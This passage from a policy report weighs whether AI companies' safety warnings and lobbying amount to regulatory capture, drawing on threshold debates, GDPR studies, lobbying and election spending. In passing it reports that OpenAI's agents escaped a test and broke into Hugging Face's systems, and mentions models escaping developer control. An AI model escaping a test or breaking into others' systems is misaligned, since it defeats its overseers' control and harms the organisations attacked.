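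The nearest evidence comes from drug approval. In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), Lacy Glenn Thomas compared American drug companies with British ones after the United States tightened its approval rules in 1962. Research productivity fell steeply at small American firms. Large ones suffered less and gained sales because they had fewer competitors. Plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation, as Fortune replied to Sacks in a headline, but an industry can thrive with very few firms in it. Waiting for approval can also hurt the company with the best new AI model, because it gives the others time to catch up.

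The effect of mandatory testing depends on who pays for it and who does it. If each developer must hire an auditor, the cost is roughly fixed per model, so a company with many customers pays the least per customer. If a government laboratory tests for free, developers avoid that cost but may wait longer for approval. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Amodei's proposals of 30 November include independent testing and government power to block unsafe models. Under those proposals, delay would matter as well as cost.

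Hassabis has suggested a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. If incumbents paid for such a body and supplied its experts, Stigler's theory would predict rules that suit them. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create a public agency instead, one that must encourage competition as well as require safety tests. They also describe how, without a statute, the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. A start-up with no lobbyists in Washington would probably have found those negotiations harder, so having no law doesn't guarantee small firms equal treatment either.

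Duties to disclose safety plans and report incidents cost less, and the largest developers already publish many of the documents. A firm that has never written them must hire people to do it. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the EU's AI Act includes figures for similar costs, although they concern ordinary high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. For a system costing about €170,000, the Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, together 5 to 9 percent of the price. But the study behind the assessment estimated that a firm without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. That is more than the price of the AI system, though a company with fifty products can spread the cost over all of them. Frontier developers would face different tasks and much larger bills,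 so these figures illustrate the problem but are not estimates of what those developers would pay.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime. Under a liability rule, a developer pays when its product does harm, and if it harms nobody it may pay only for insurance and legal advice. Liability can even favour small firms, which helps competition but harms safety. A start-up with $5 million in assets cannot pay a $5 billion judgment, so it has less to lose than Google does from the same accident.

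Liability is especially difficult for developers of open-weight models, because they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it or see what users do to it. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent even modified copies of their models from causing catastrophic harm. That responsibility would have passed to whoever modified the model only if the modification used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The direct burden would have fallen on companies as large as Meta, because few others could afford to train a covered model. Start-ups would have been affected indirectly if Meta had stopped giving its models away.

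### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, gives more direct evidence of how costly rules change a digital market. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examined more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside suppliers they used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the law took effect, websites reduced their use of these suppliers by 15 percent for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 percent.

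Economists usually measure concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. In a hypothetical market where three firms have 50, 30 and 20 percent, the sum is 0.38. If the shares change to 60, 25 and 15 percent, the sum rises 17 percent, to 0.445. A rise of that size would be serious if it lasted, but Johnson and his co-authors found that both overall effects had faded by the end of 2018. The effects persisted among advertising suppliers, the group regulators watched most closely.

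*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) found a more drastic change among smartphone apps. The researchers followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that launches of new ones fell by half. Many of the lost apps had few users. The fall in launches may matter more, because nobody can tell in advance which new app will become popular. The estimates depend heavily on timing, so other changes in Google's store around May 2018 could have contributed to the declines.

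In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) compared companies by how much their industries sold to the EU, and estimated that the GDPR reduced the profits of exposed companies by about 8 percent. Small technology companies lost considerably more than the average, but the researchers found no significant effect on the largest ones.

These studies suggest that an expensive rule covering everyone would favour large AI companies. They are weaker evidence about the effects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Most GDPR duties apply even to a single programmer with one app, whereas both state laws reserve their main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The GDPR also restricts the use of personal data, on which many of the affected businesses depended, while a duty to publish a safety plan doesn't limit the data a developer can use. And the web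 had thousands of suppliers that a rule could drive out, while only a handful of companies train frontier models, mainly because the computers are so expensive.

The evidence from websites may apply even to laws that exempt small AI developers. Websites kept the largest suppliers partly because each site had to decide which suppliers it could trust to comply. A bank choosing an AI model may make the same kind of decision and ask for the safety documents that the law requires only of OpenAI or Google. An exempt developer would then have to write them anyway or lose the customer.

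### Sacks against the 10²⁵ threshold

Sacks objects to a draft federal bill that, he says, Anthropic wrote and circulated in Congress. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. In a 17 October post, quoted in part in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he granted that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". But he predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

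Sacks returned to the subject in a post on 30 November, after Amodei published his second essay. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces much of the post, in which Sacks wrote that today's frontier models use about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that 10²⁵ is an outdated figure borrowed from the EU. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he also argued that richer companies could absorb the costs more easily than small firms and independent developers. The article calls these "fixed costs" and connects them to his earlier argument that small specialised models put pressure on the big closed ones because they are cheaper and faster.

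Amodei had already answered the general charge in the essay. Hot Air quotes him as saying that the regulation Anthropic has supported "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Freedom Bunker adds that Anthropic has long pointed to the exemptions for smaller developers in bills it supported.

The exemptions are a good answer for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and no large parent company is exempt from the main duties of both, even if it somehow trains a model with 10²⁷ operations. But a rule can fall "disproportionately" on frontier companies in dollars and still take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If a rule cost Anthropic $100 million and a firm with $50 million in revenue $5 million, it would take 10 percent of the small firm's revenue and well under 1 percent of Anthropic's.

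The evidence supports Sacks's claim that 10²⁵ no longer marks the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, had counted more than 30 models above that level by June 2025. By the figures used earlier, a start-up could train such a model for about $14 million, which many investors can afford. If the federal bill relied on computing power alone, some start-ups training these models would have to comply, but adding a revenue test like California's would exempt most of them.

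His argument is weaker for small custom models that a firm trains itself. Engineers estimate training operations by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, then by six. A firm that adapts a model with 8 billion parameters using a billion tokens of company documents performs about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is 1/200,000 of the threshold.

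If a firm adapts someone else's very large model and the law adds the original training to the firm's own small contribution, a company that spent a few thousand dollars could become the developer of a frontier model. SB 53 counts both the original training and later modifications toward its threshold, but its revenue test protects small firms from the main duties. Drafters can also avoid the problem by making a firm responsible only if its own modifications are large, as SB 1047 would have done. Sacks's worry about custom models is therefore a good reason to check the definitions in a bill, but it does not show that every safety law would prevent such models.

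Foreign competition weakens the idea that the bill would protect Anthropic. Hot Air complains that Amodei's proposals would bind only American laboratories. If so, Anthropic would be raising its own costs but not those of Chinese developers of open-weight models, the reverse of what Salop and Scheffman described. A law that covered every model on sale in the United States would protect Anthropic much better.

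### When training gets cheaper

A threshold set in computing operations stays fixed as the technology changes. If the price of computing halves every two years, the $14 million training run will cost $3.5 million in four years, and many more firms will be able to afford to exceed the threshold. By then, their models may be ordinary products. In its comments on a California policy report, LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that governments would eventually want to remove obligations from models that turned out not to need special attention.

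LawAI warned that thresholds can also miss dangerous models, because better methods let developers get more out of the same computing power. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an early example in December 2024, when it reported results close to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o from its V3 model, trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, below even the EU's threshold. A lower threshold may therefore have an honest purpose, since it would catch efficient models that are as dangerous as larger ones. But it would also catch harmless models from small firms, because regulators cannot tell the two apart by the number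 of operations.

The venture capital firm a16z, which Andreessen co-founded, concludes that thresholds based on computing power or training cost are unlikely to shield start-ups, and suggests using revenue instead. Like Sacks, it has a financial interest in the answer. The suggestion fits the arithmetic above, because revenue is a better guide than computing power to whether a firm can afford $10 million. But revenue doesn't reliably show how dangerous a firm's models are. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. A company like that could train a model as capable as any in the world and stay below $500 million in revenue.

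Lawmakers could set different requirements for different firms, such as a cheap incident report for anyone with a very capable model and expensive audits only for large companies. They would still have to update the thresholds, and LawAI expects them to leave out any procedure for doing so unless someone champions it. SB 53 does include one. California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions each year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. Under any law that relies only on the number of operations used in training, incumbents could therefore gain a barrier without lobbying for a lower threshold, if the old one stays in place until cheaper training brings their small competitors above it.

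## What AI companies have asked of lawmakers

If AI companies warn of danger to keep competitors out, we should expect them to ask lawmakers for binding rules, such as a licence requirement for training models, that cost smaller or open competitors more than they cost the companies themselves. On a rival account, companies will ask for weak or voluntary rules, or for a mild federal law that stops states from enforcing stricter ones (pre-emption). Executives look after their own interests in both accounts, but the two lead to nearly opposite predictions about lobbying.

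Some requests would fit neither account. A company that supports strict rules for itself and exemptions for small firms takes on obligations without gaining protection from start-ups. It may be acting from conviction. It may also want to burden other large developers. Anthropic's main competitors, for example, are OpenAI and Google, and a duty to publish safety tests adds little work for a company that already publishes them.

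### OpenAI in Washington and Brussels

At the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, Altman proposed a federal agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and withdraw the licence from companies that broke its safety standards. He said regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that he did not want to slow down start-ups or open source. Six days later, in *Governance of superintelligence*, a post on OpenAI's website, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also proposed exempting models below a significant capability threshold. They opposed halting development, which they thought would require something like a global surveillance regime.

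Ng feared a licensing requirement more than any other rule, and it would suit a company already in the lead. The exemption only slightly weakens the claim that licensing would create a barrier to entry, because Altman gave no figure for the threshold. If the agency had set it low, start-ups would have needed licences too.

In Europe, OpenAI had been asking for less regulation. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), by Billy Perrigo of *Time*, describes a paper the company sent to European officials in September 2022. OpenAI argued that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could use it for high-risk purposes. Under the draft AI Act, high-risk systems were subject to duties such as risk management and human oversight. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave general-purpose models a shorter list of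 duties instead. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, so OpenAI's paper may have made little difference.

OpenAI had a reasonable case, since the same model can write limericks or screen job applicants. But its argument moved the heavier duties onto the firms that build products with its models, many of them much smaller. Its conduct in Washington and Brussels is consistent with accepting regulation of future systems while resisting regulation of those already on sale.

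By 2025 Altman had turned against prior approval. At a Senate hearing that May, Senator Ted Cruz asked what a heavy-handed system of government approval would do to America's position in AI, and Altman said it would be "disastrous".

### California's safety bills

California's SB 1047 would have covered only very expensive AI models. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that the federal government should handle AI risks and that the bill could drive engineers out of the state. Google and Meta also opposed it, while Musk, who owns xAI, supported it.

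Opposition from three of the largest developers is weaker evidence against the entry-barrier claim than it appears. A law that applies only to the largest developers does not protect them from new competitors, so even a company that wanted an entry barrier would have had little reason to support it. OpenAI's opposition does show that the company's enthusiasm for regulation in 2023 had limits.

Anthropic first offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it, among other things by removing the state's power to penalise developers before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of these changes, the company told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei attributes his mixed feelings to the danger of writing detailed rules too early, which he says Anthropic learned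 from its own safety policy. If the rules are a fixed list, requirements that matter very little could take up 95 percent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks might not be listed. This objection is sensible, but a company that simply disliked the cost could also raise it.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the milder disclosure law, in September 2025, three weeks before the governor signed it. OpenAI had written to the governor in August, asking California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had made similar commitments to the EU or the federal government. Meta called the law a positive step after it passed.

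Anthropic gave up little by supporting SB 53. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports Amodei's June 2025 argument that his company already published such information and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies. He wanted a law because companies might stop disclosing as their models became more powerful. The law would therefore mainly burden large developers that had disclosed less. That could give Anthropic a slight advantage over them, but it gives none over exempt start-ups. Amodei says Anthropic also supported New York's RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois, SB 315.

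Two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, addressed who should certify or audit AI. In its original form, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Certifiers that compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did when the banks selling mortgage securities paid for the ratings. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of independence. A large developer could gain more from a lenient auditor than from any threshold in a statute, and this would be regulatory capture even if it didn't raise competitors' costs.

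### The fight over state laws

State laws matter so much to the companies because Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed relief from state rules for developers that cooperated with the federal government (Exame, *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA*, 2026). In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's tax bill. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to accept the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

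Amodei opposed the ban in the *New York Times*, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" and asking for a federal disclosure standard. Without one, he wrote, the ban would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy.

Pre-emption without a federal replacement fits the weak-rules account almost perfectly and is hard to reconcile with the entry-barrier claim. Complying with fifty different state laws is a fixed cost, which is harder for small firms to bear, so a company that wanted to burden start-ups should oppose pre-emption. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's opposition to pre-emption could hurt small firms, although the state laws it has backed in California and New York mostly exempt them.

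*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report published by Ya Libnan, describes a proposal senators were discussing by September 2026. The commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test their products. The government could also ask federal courts to block unsafe models. In return, states could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models. A company could support the proposal because it wanted federal oversight or because it wanted to avoid those state laws.

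Amodei has since rejected the broad version of the trade. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes him as saying that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Lawsuits are a bigger threat to a company as rich as Anthropic than to a start-up, so neither account predicts his position on them.

### Anthropic's turn to binding rules

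In his June essay, Amodei asked for much more than disclosure. He compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that models above a computing threshold undergo mandatory testing by a qualified outsider, either a public agency or private evaluators under government inspection. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and the use of AI to automate research that could make the first three risks worse. The government could block a model that failed. He also wanted safeguards against political favouritism.

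He said disclosure laws had felt like all that was possible until the dangers became clearer, and cited Claude Mythos Preview as the turning point. But his account of the earlier years is incomplete. In July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release. Anthropic therefore asked for mandatory tests in 2023, settled for disclosure in 2025 and asked for tests again in 2026, after its products had become much more valuable.

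The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress was narrower than the essay. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, citing Politico, says the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The risk would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could bring a case, and only before federal judges in the District of Columbia. AI companies might pay the evaluators' salaries. Anthropic replied that the bill represented the framework it had advocated since June.

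Truthout called this lax, while Sacks complained that the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover much of Silicon Valley. Both objections could be correct. A law that makes many firms pay for testing but rarely lets the government stop anyone would suit an incumbent very well, because the testing would burden its competitors and its own models would stay on sale. This is the best evidence that Anthropic's requests match the entry-barrier claim, but it is incomplete because the effect depends on whether the bill also exempts firms with little revenue. Anthropic is not alone in using the word "imminent". The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary restrict a developer in case of "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*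 (2026). It would also scale its audits to each company's revenue and resources.

### OpenAI's call and the White House accord

*OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters) reports that the company asked for such rules on 9 September 2026. Two months earlier, its agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Trump dismissed such requests on 14 September, asking when anyone had seen industry leaders call for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN. Industry leaders may never have done so, but most of the bills before Congress would not have bankrupted OpenAI or Anthropic. Neither company supported the exception, a permanent ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were preparing.

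On 29 September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, board supervision and outside audits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

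The weak-rules account predicts a voluntary accord, but signing one shows little about what a company would prefer. Trump was offering nothing stronger, and refusing him in public would have been risky. Anthropic had asked for a binding law in June and asked again in November. The accord is better evidence of what Meta preferred, since Meta had resisted binding rules for years and could now point to a promise instead.

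### The proposals of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a law, covering risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI, and the overall pace of progress. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block either step. Outside evaluators would get access similar to an employee's, as in banking supervision. A developer with a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei gave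 no figures for those thresholds. He wanted the law to apply only to frontier companies.

OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds, and that OpenAI would base these partly on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. It is calculated from the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over N tokens:

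- perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln p)

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, and if the probability rises to one half, perplexity falls to 2. Two companies can compare results only if they test on the same text and divide it into tokens in comparable ways. A company that calculates its own score could also choose favourable text. Someone would have to supervise the measurement, but the essay proposes shared industry standards without naming a law or an enforcer. Altman called it "a high-level idea".

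Amodei's critics noticed that Anthropic was ahead when he asked everyone to slow down in his September essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company was beating OpenAI and preparing to sell shares. A freeze on all training would preserve the leader's position. But the waiting period starts when a company has a much more capable model, so it would slow the leader first and give the others up to three months to catch up.

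The capability thresholds are more likely to protect established companies. According to Diario TI, Amodei says Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and will add more than 100. A new company trying to build frontier models might need a comparable team before a regulator let it proceed, though a company selling only smaller models would not.

Hot Air suspects a different kind of capture. It argues that the evaluators would come from a movement largely funded by Anthropic's founders, investors and friends, so Anthropic's associates would end up controlling its competitors. The shared funding and friendships are a good reason for strict rules on conflicts of interest. But Hot Air cites no case in which an evaluator favoured Anthropic, and Amodei's plan lets government agencies do the testing. thezvi worries instead that evaluators will have too little power.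 He thinks the companies have already fallen short of their promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Others want much stricter rules. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei's plan is more detailed and sets firmer limits than the plans from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but Casar responded by repeating his call for a ban.

| Date | Company | Position | Binding law? |
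|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2022 | OpenAI | GPT-3 should not itself count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act | Fewer duties |
| May 2023 | OpenAI | Federal licences above a capability threshold | Yes |
| July 2023 | Anthropic | Safety tests before release | Yes |
| Aug 2024 | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Against SB 1047 | No |
| Aug 2024 | Anthropic | Amended SB 1047 probably worth its costs | Yes, with doubts |
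| March 2025 | OpenAI | Relief from state laws in return for cooperation | No |
| June 2025 | Anthropic | Against the ten-year ban on state laws; for a federal disclosure standard | Yes |
| Aug 2025 | OpenAI | EU or federal commitments should satisfy state rules | Weaker state duties |
| Sept 2025 | Anthropic | For SB 53 | Yes |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Mandatory testing and government power to block models | Yes |
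| 9 Sept 2026 | OpenAI | Mandatory national safety rules | Yes |
| 29 Sept 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | White House accord | No |
| 30 Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Five principles for a law on frontier companies | Yes |
| 30 Nov 2026 | OpenAI | Shared limits on the capability of superintelligence | None named |

### Lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent more on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 than in any previous quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by POGO, which monitors the federal government, puts their combined spending at about $7.5 million. The companies' own filings, as reported by Infobae, add up to $5.79 million: $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Those methods make the companies hard to compare, but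 they cannot change the sum of the three figures, so POGO must have counted something more, and the lower total is safer to use.

Older technology companies still spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Anthropic spent slightly less than that, about $5.64 million, in the first nine months of the year. This total adds its third-quarter spending to the half-year figure in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Anthropic's spending nearly tripled in the first half of the year, and OpenAI's nearly doubled. These are tiny sums for such companies. Anthropic's third-quarter lobbying cost about 0.01 percent of its revenue, so even a small chance of a favourable law would justify the expense.

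The lobbying totals don't show what a company wanted. Exame points out that a company that lists a bill in its filing may support or oppose it, and that the filing doesn't show whether the lobbying worked. The subjects of the lobbying are slightly more informative. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026), Anthropic lobbied on children's safety, chip exports and the electricity costs of data centres, while OpenAI lobbied on copyright, safety oversight, cybersecurity assessments and antitrust protection for sharing information.

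The antitrust request matters to concerns about regulatory capture. Competitors that agree to hold back a product normally risk prosecution, because customers lose when rivals stop competing. AI companies may need to share information about dangerous behaviour in their models, and may need legal protection to do so, but a broad exemption would also let them coordinate on prices and release dates.

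### Election spending

Both sides spent far more on elections. Most of the money went through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Andreessen, his firm a16z and Brockman backed Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation. Amodei and Anthropic backed Public First, which wants stricter rules, and Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to it in February 2026.

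After the November elections, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that Public First had spent more than $63 million, by the group's own figures, and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was clearly wrong about these two groups when he told POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

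Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed won their seats, compared with 41 of 48 for Leading the Future. These win rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analysed the spending for The Intercept shortly before the vote. He found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). He also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules.

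The largest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June. The act largely spares start-ups, so Leading the Future's investors were protecting more than start-ups when they tried to defeat him. They may have feared that similar laws would spread or grow stricter, and one of them, a16z, also owns shares in OpenAI.

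Brockman had already given Leading the Future $25 million. After the Bores race, he withdrew a planned second gift of the same size amid protests from OpenAI's employees. His donations were personal, but they are awkward for OpenAI, which says it wants binding rules, because its president helped fund the main campaign against them. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* identifies pre-emption as a central dispute between the opposing groups. OpenAI's 2025 proposal was closer to Leading the Future's position on that issue.

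Anthropic's money helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's AI law. A company that helps elect lawmakers can expect access to them, whatever it believes about safety. This fits Stigler's theory that industries shape regulation for their own benefit. But if Anthropic wanted protection from start-ups, Wiener was an odd choice, because both of his bills mainly burdened companies like Anthropic.

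### What the sceptics stand to gain

Some of the people who dismiss the danger or allege capture also have large commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips used to train AI, so anything that slows training or limits exports threatens its sales. It spent $640,000 on lobbying in 2024 and more than $6 million in the first nine months of 2026, according to Infobae. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei, in his November essay, supported three bills to tighten controls on exports of advanced American technology, including closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and accused him of believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied ever saying this.

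The export bills are also some of the best evidence for the entry-barrier claim. Unlike testing rules that bind only American companies, export controls would make it harder for Chinese developers to get chips. Amodei supports the bills on national security grounds, and many people with no shares in Anthropic agree with him. But if Congress passes the bills, his company will face weaker foreign competition.

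Meta gave away its Llama models for years and had reason to fear liability for what others did with them. In February 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections to help candidates friendly to the AI industry.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion the following March. The company is developing an alternative to language models, which LeCun considers a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the warnings about those models are exaggerated and his investors are more likely to profit. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude in a largely automated spying campaign, he told an American senator that people seeking regulatory capture were playing him, using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

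Venture investors own shares in many start-ups that a strict law could burden. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million during the election campaign, mainly to Republicans. By the roofer's test from the beginning of this report, listeners should discount the investors' assurances just as they discount Amodei's warnings. Karpf and other academics have no comparable investment in the outcome, so their arguments need less of a discount.

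### What researchers have found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies might capture American regulation. The experts mainly feared that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. They mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which problems lawmakers consider) in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, the capture of academic research in 10, and the capture of the media in 7.

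These results favour the weak-rules account, but they are only opinions about what companies do and might achieve. Seventeen interviewees are also too few to represent the field, and the interviews took place before the companies called for binding rules in 2026. Agenda-setting is consistent with the critics' suspicion about extinction warnings, since a company could set the agenda by warning of a distant danger.

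In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 patterns of corporate capture, which they had drawn from earlier research and media reports. The articles were published around the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The researchers found 249 cases. The most common kinds were promoting favourable narratives, most often the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and evading laws on subjects such as privacy, copyright and labour or interpreting them in disputed ways.

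If companies mostly tell governments that rules are harmful, they are not mostly using fear to get rules. However, the 249 cases show what journalists chose to report around four events, not what lobbyists said in private. A common pattern may also have less effect than one that appears once at the right moment. The events took place between 2023 and early 2025, and the companies are asking for different things now.

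*Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, argues that safety work can weaken oversight, because companies can use evaluations, alignment techniques and open model releases to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. For example, a company can offer legislators tests it designed in place of a law. The later White House accord is similar, because its signatories promised audits but accepted no legal duty. The paper is a conceptual analysis and does not estimate how often companies use these practices this way or how often they succeed.

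### How well each account fits

The weak-rules account fits most of the industry better than the entry-barrier claim does, most of the time. Google and Meta fought California's SB 1047, and Google, Meta and Microsoft all lobbied against state laws. Nvidia has mainly wanted freedom to export. OpenAI's 2023 licence proposal is the strongest early evidence for the entry-barrier claim, but the company was lobbying to soften European rules before then and opposed California's a year later. From 2024 until the summer of 2026, OpenAI's requests fit the weak-rules account closely.

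Anthropic's record is mixed. It weakened SB 1047 before giving it qualified approval, then supported disclosure laws that placed little burden on it. Since June 2026 it has asked for rules that would restrict it tightly, and it wants to preserve both state laws and its own legal liability. A company interested only in weak rules would not do this. The 10²⁵ threshold in its draft bill and its support for export controls fit the entry-barrier claim, although both could have honest purposes. If Anthropic resisted adding a revenue exemption like California's to the federal bill, Sacks's accusation would be much more convincing.

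The companies' turn towards binding rules in 2026 has at least two explanations besides a wish to keep competitors out. They may have become more worried, since AI agents had by then broken into real organisations. They may also have concluded that regulation was coming and that it was better to help write it. The Business Times notes that the Democrats' victories in November made safety legislation more likely, and by then two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. An executive facing a possible ban on superintelligence could ask for a 90-day waiting period out of prudence.

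That second explanation fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. Anthropic made its request in June, when it faced a hostile president and no prospect of an early law. OpenAI waited until its own agents had attacked another company. It requested mandatory rules in September, but in its November essay it retreated to standards that nobody would enforce.

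## Whether the people giving the warnings believe them

Lobbying records show what a company wanted from lawmakers, but they don't establish what its executives believe, since an executive can ask for a law he thinks pointless or oppose one he thinks necessary. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) found it easy to tell what the executives believe, and called the hype, distraction and regulatory-capture stories all "clearly false". He argued that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside, and that the company leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. He added that the supposed plots would be very stupid.

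### What the founders said early on

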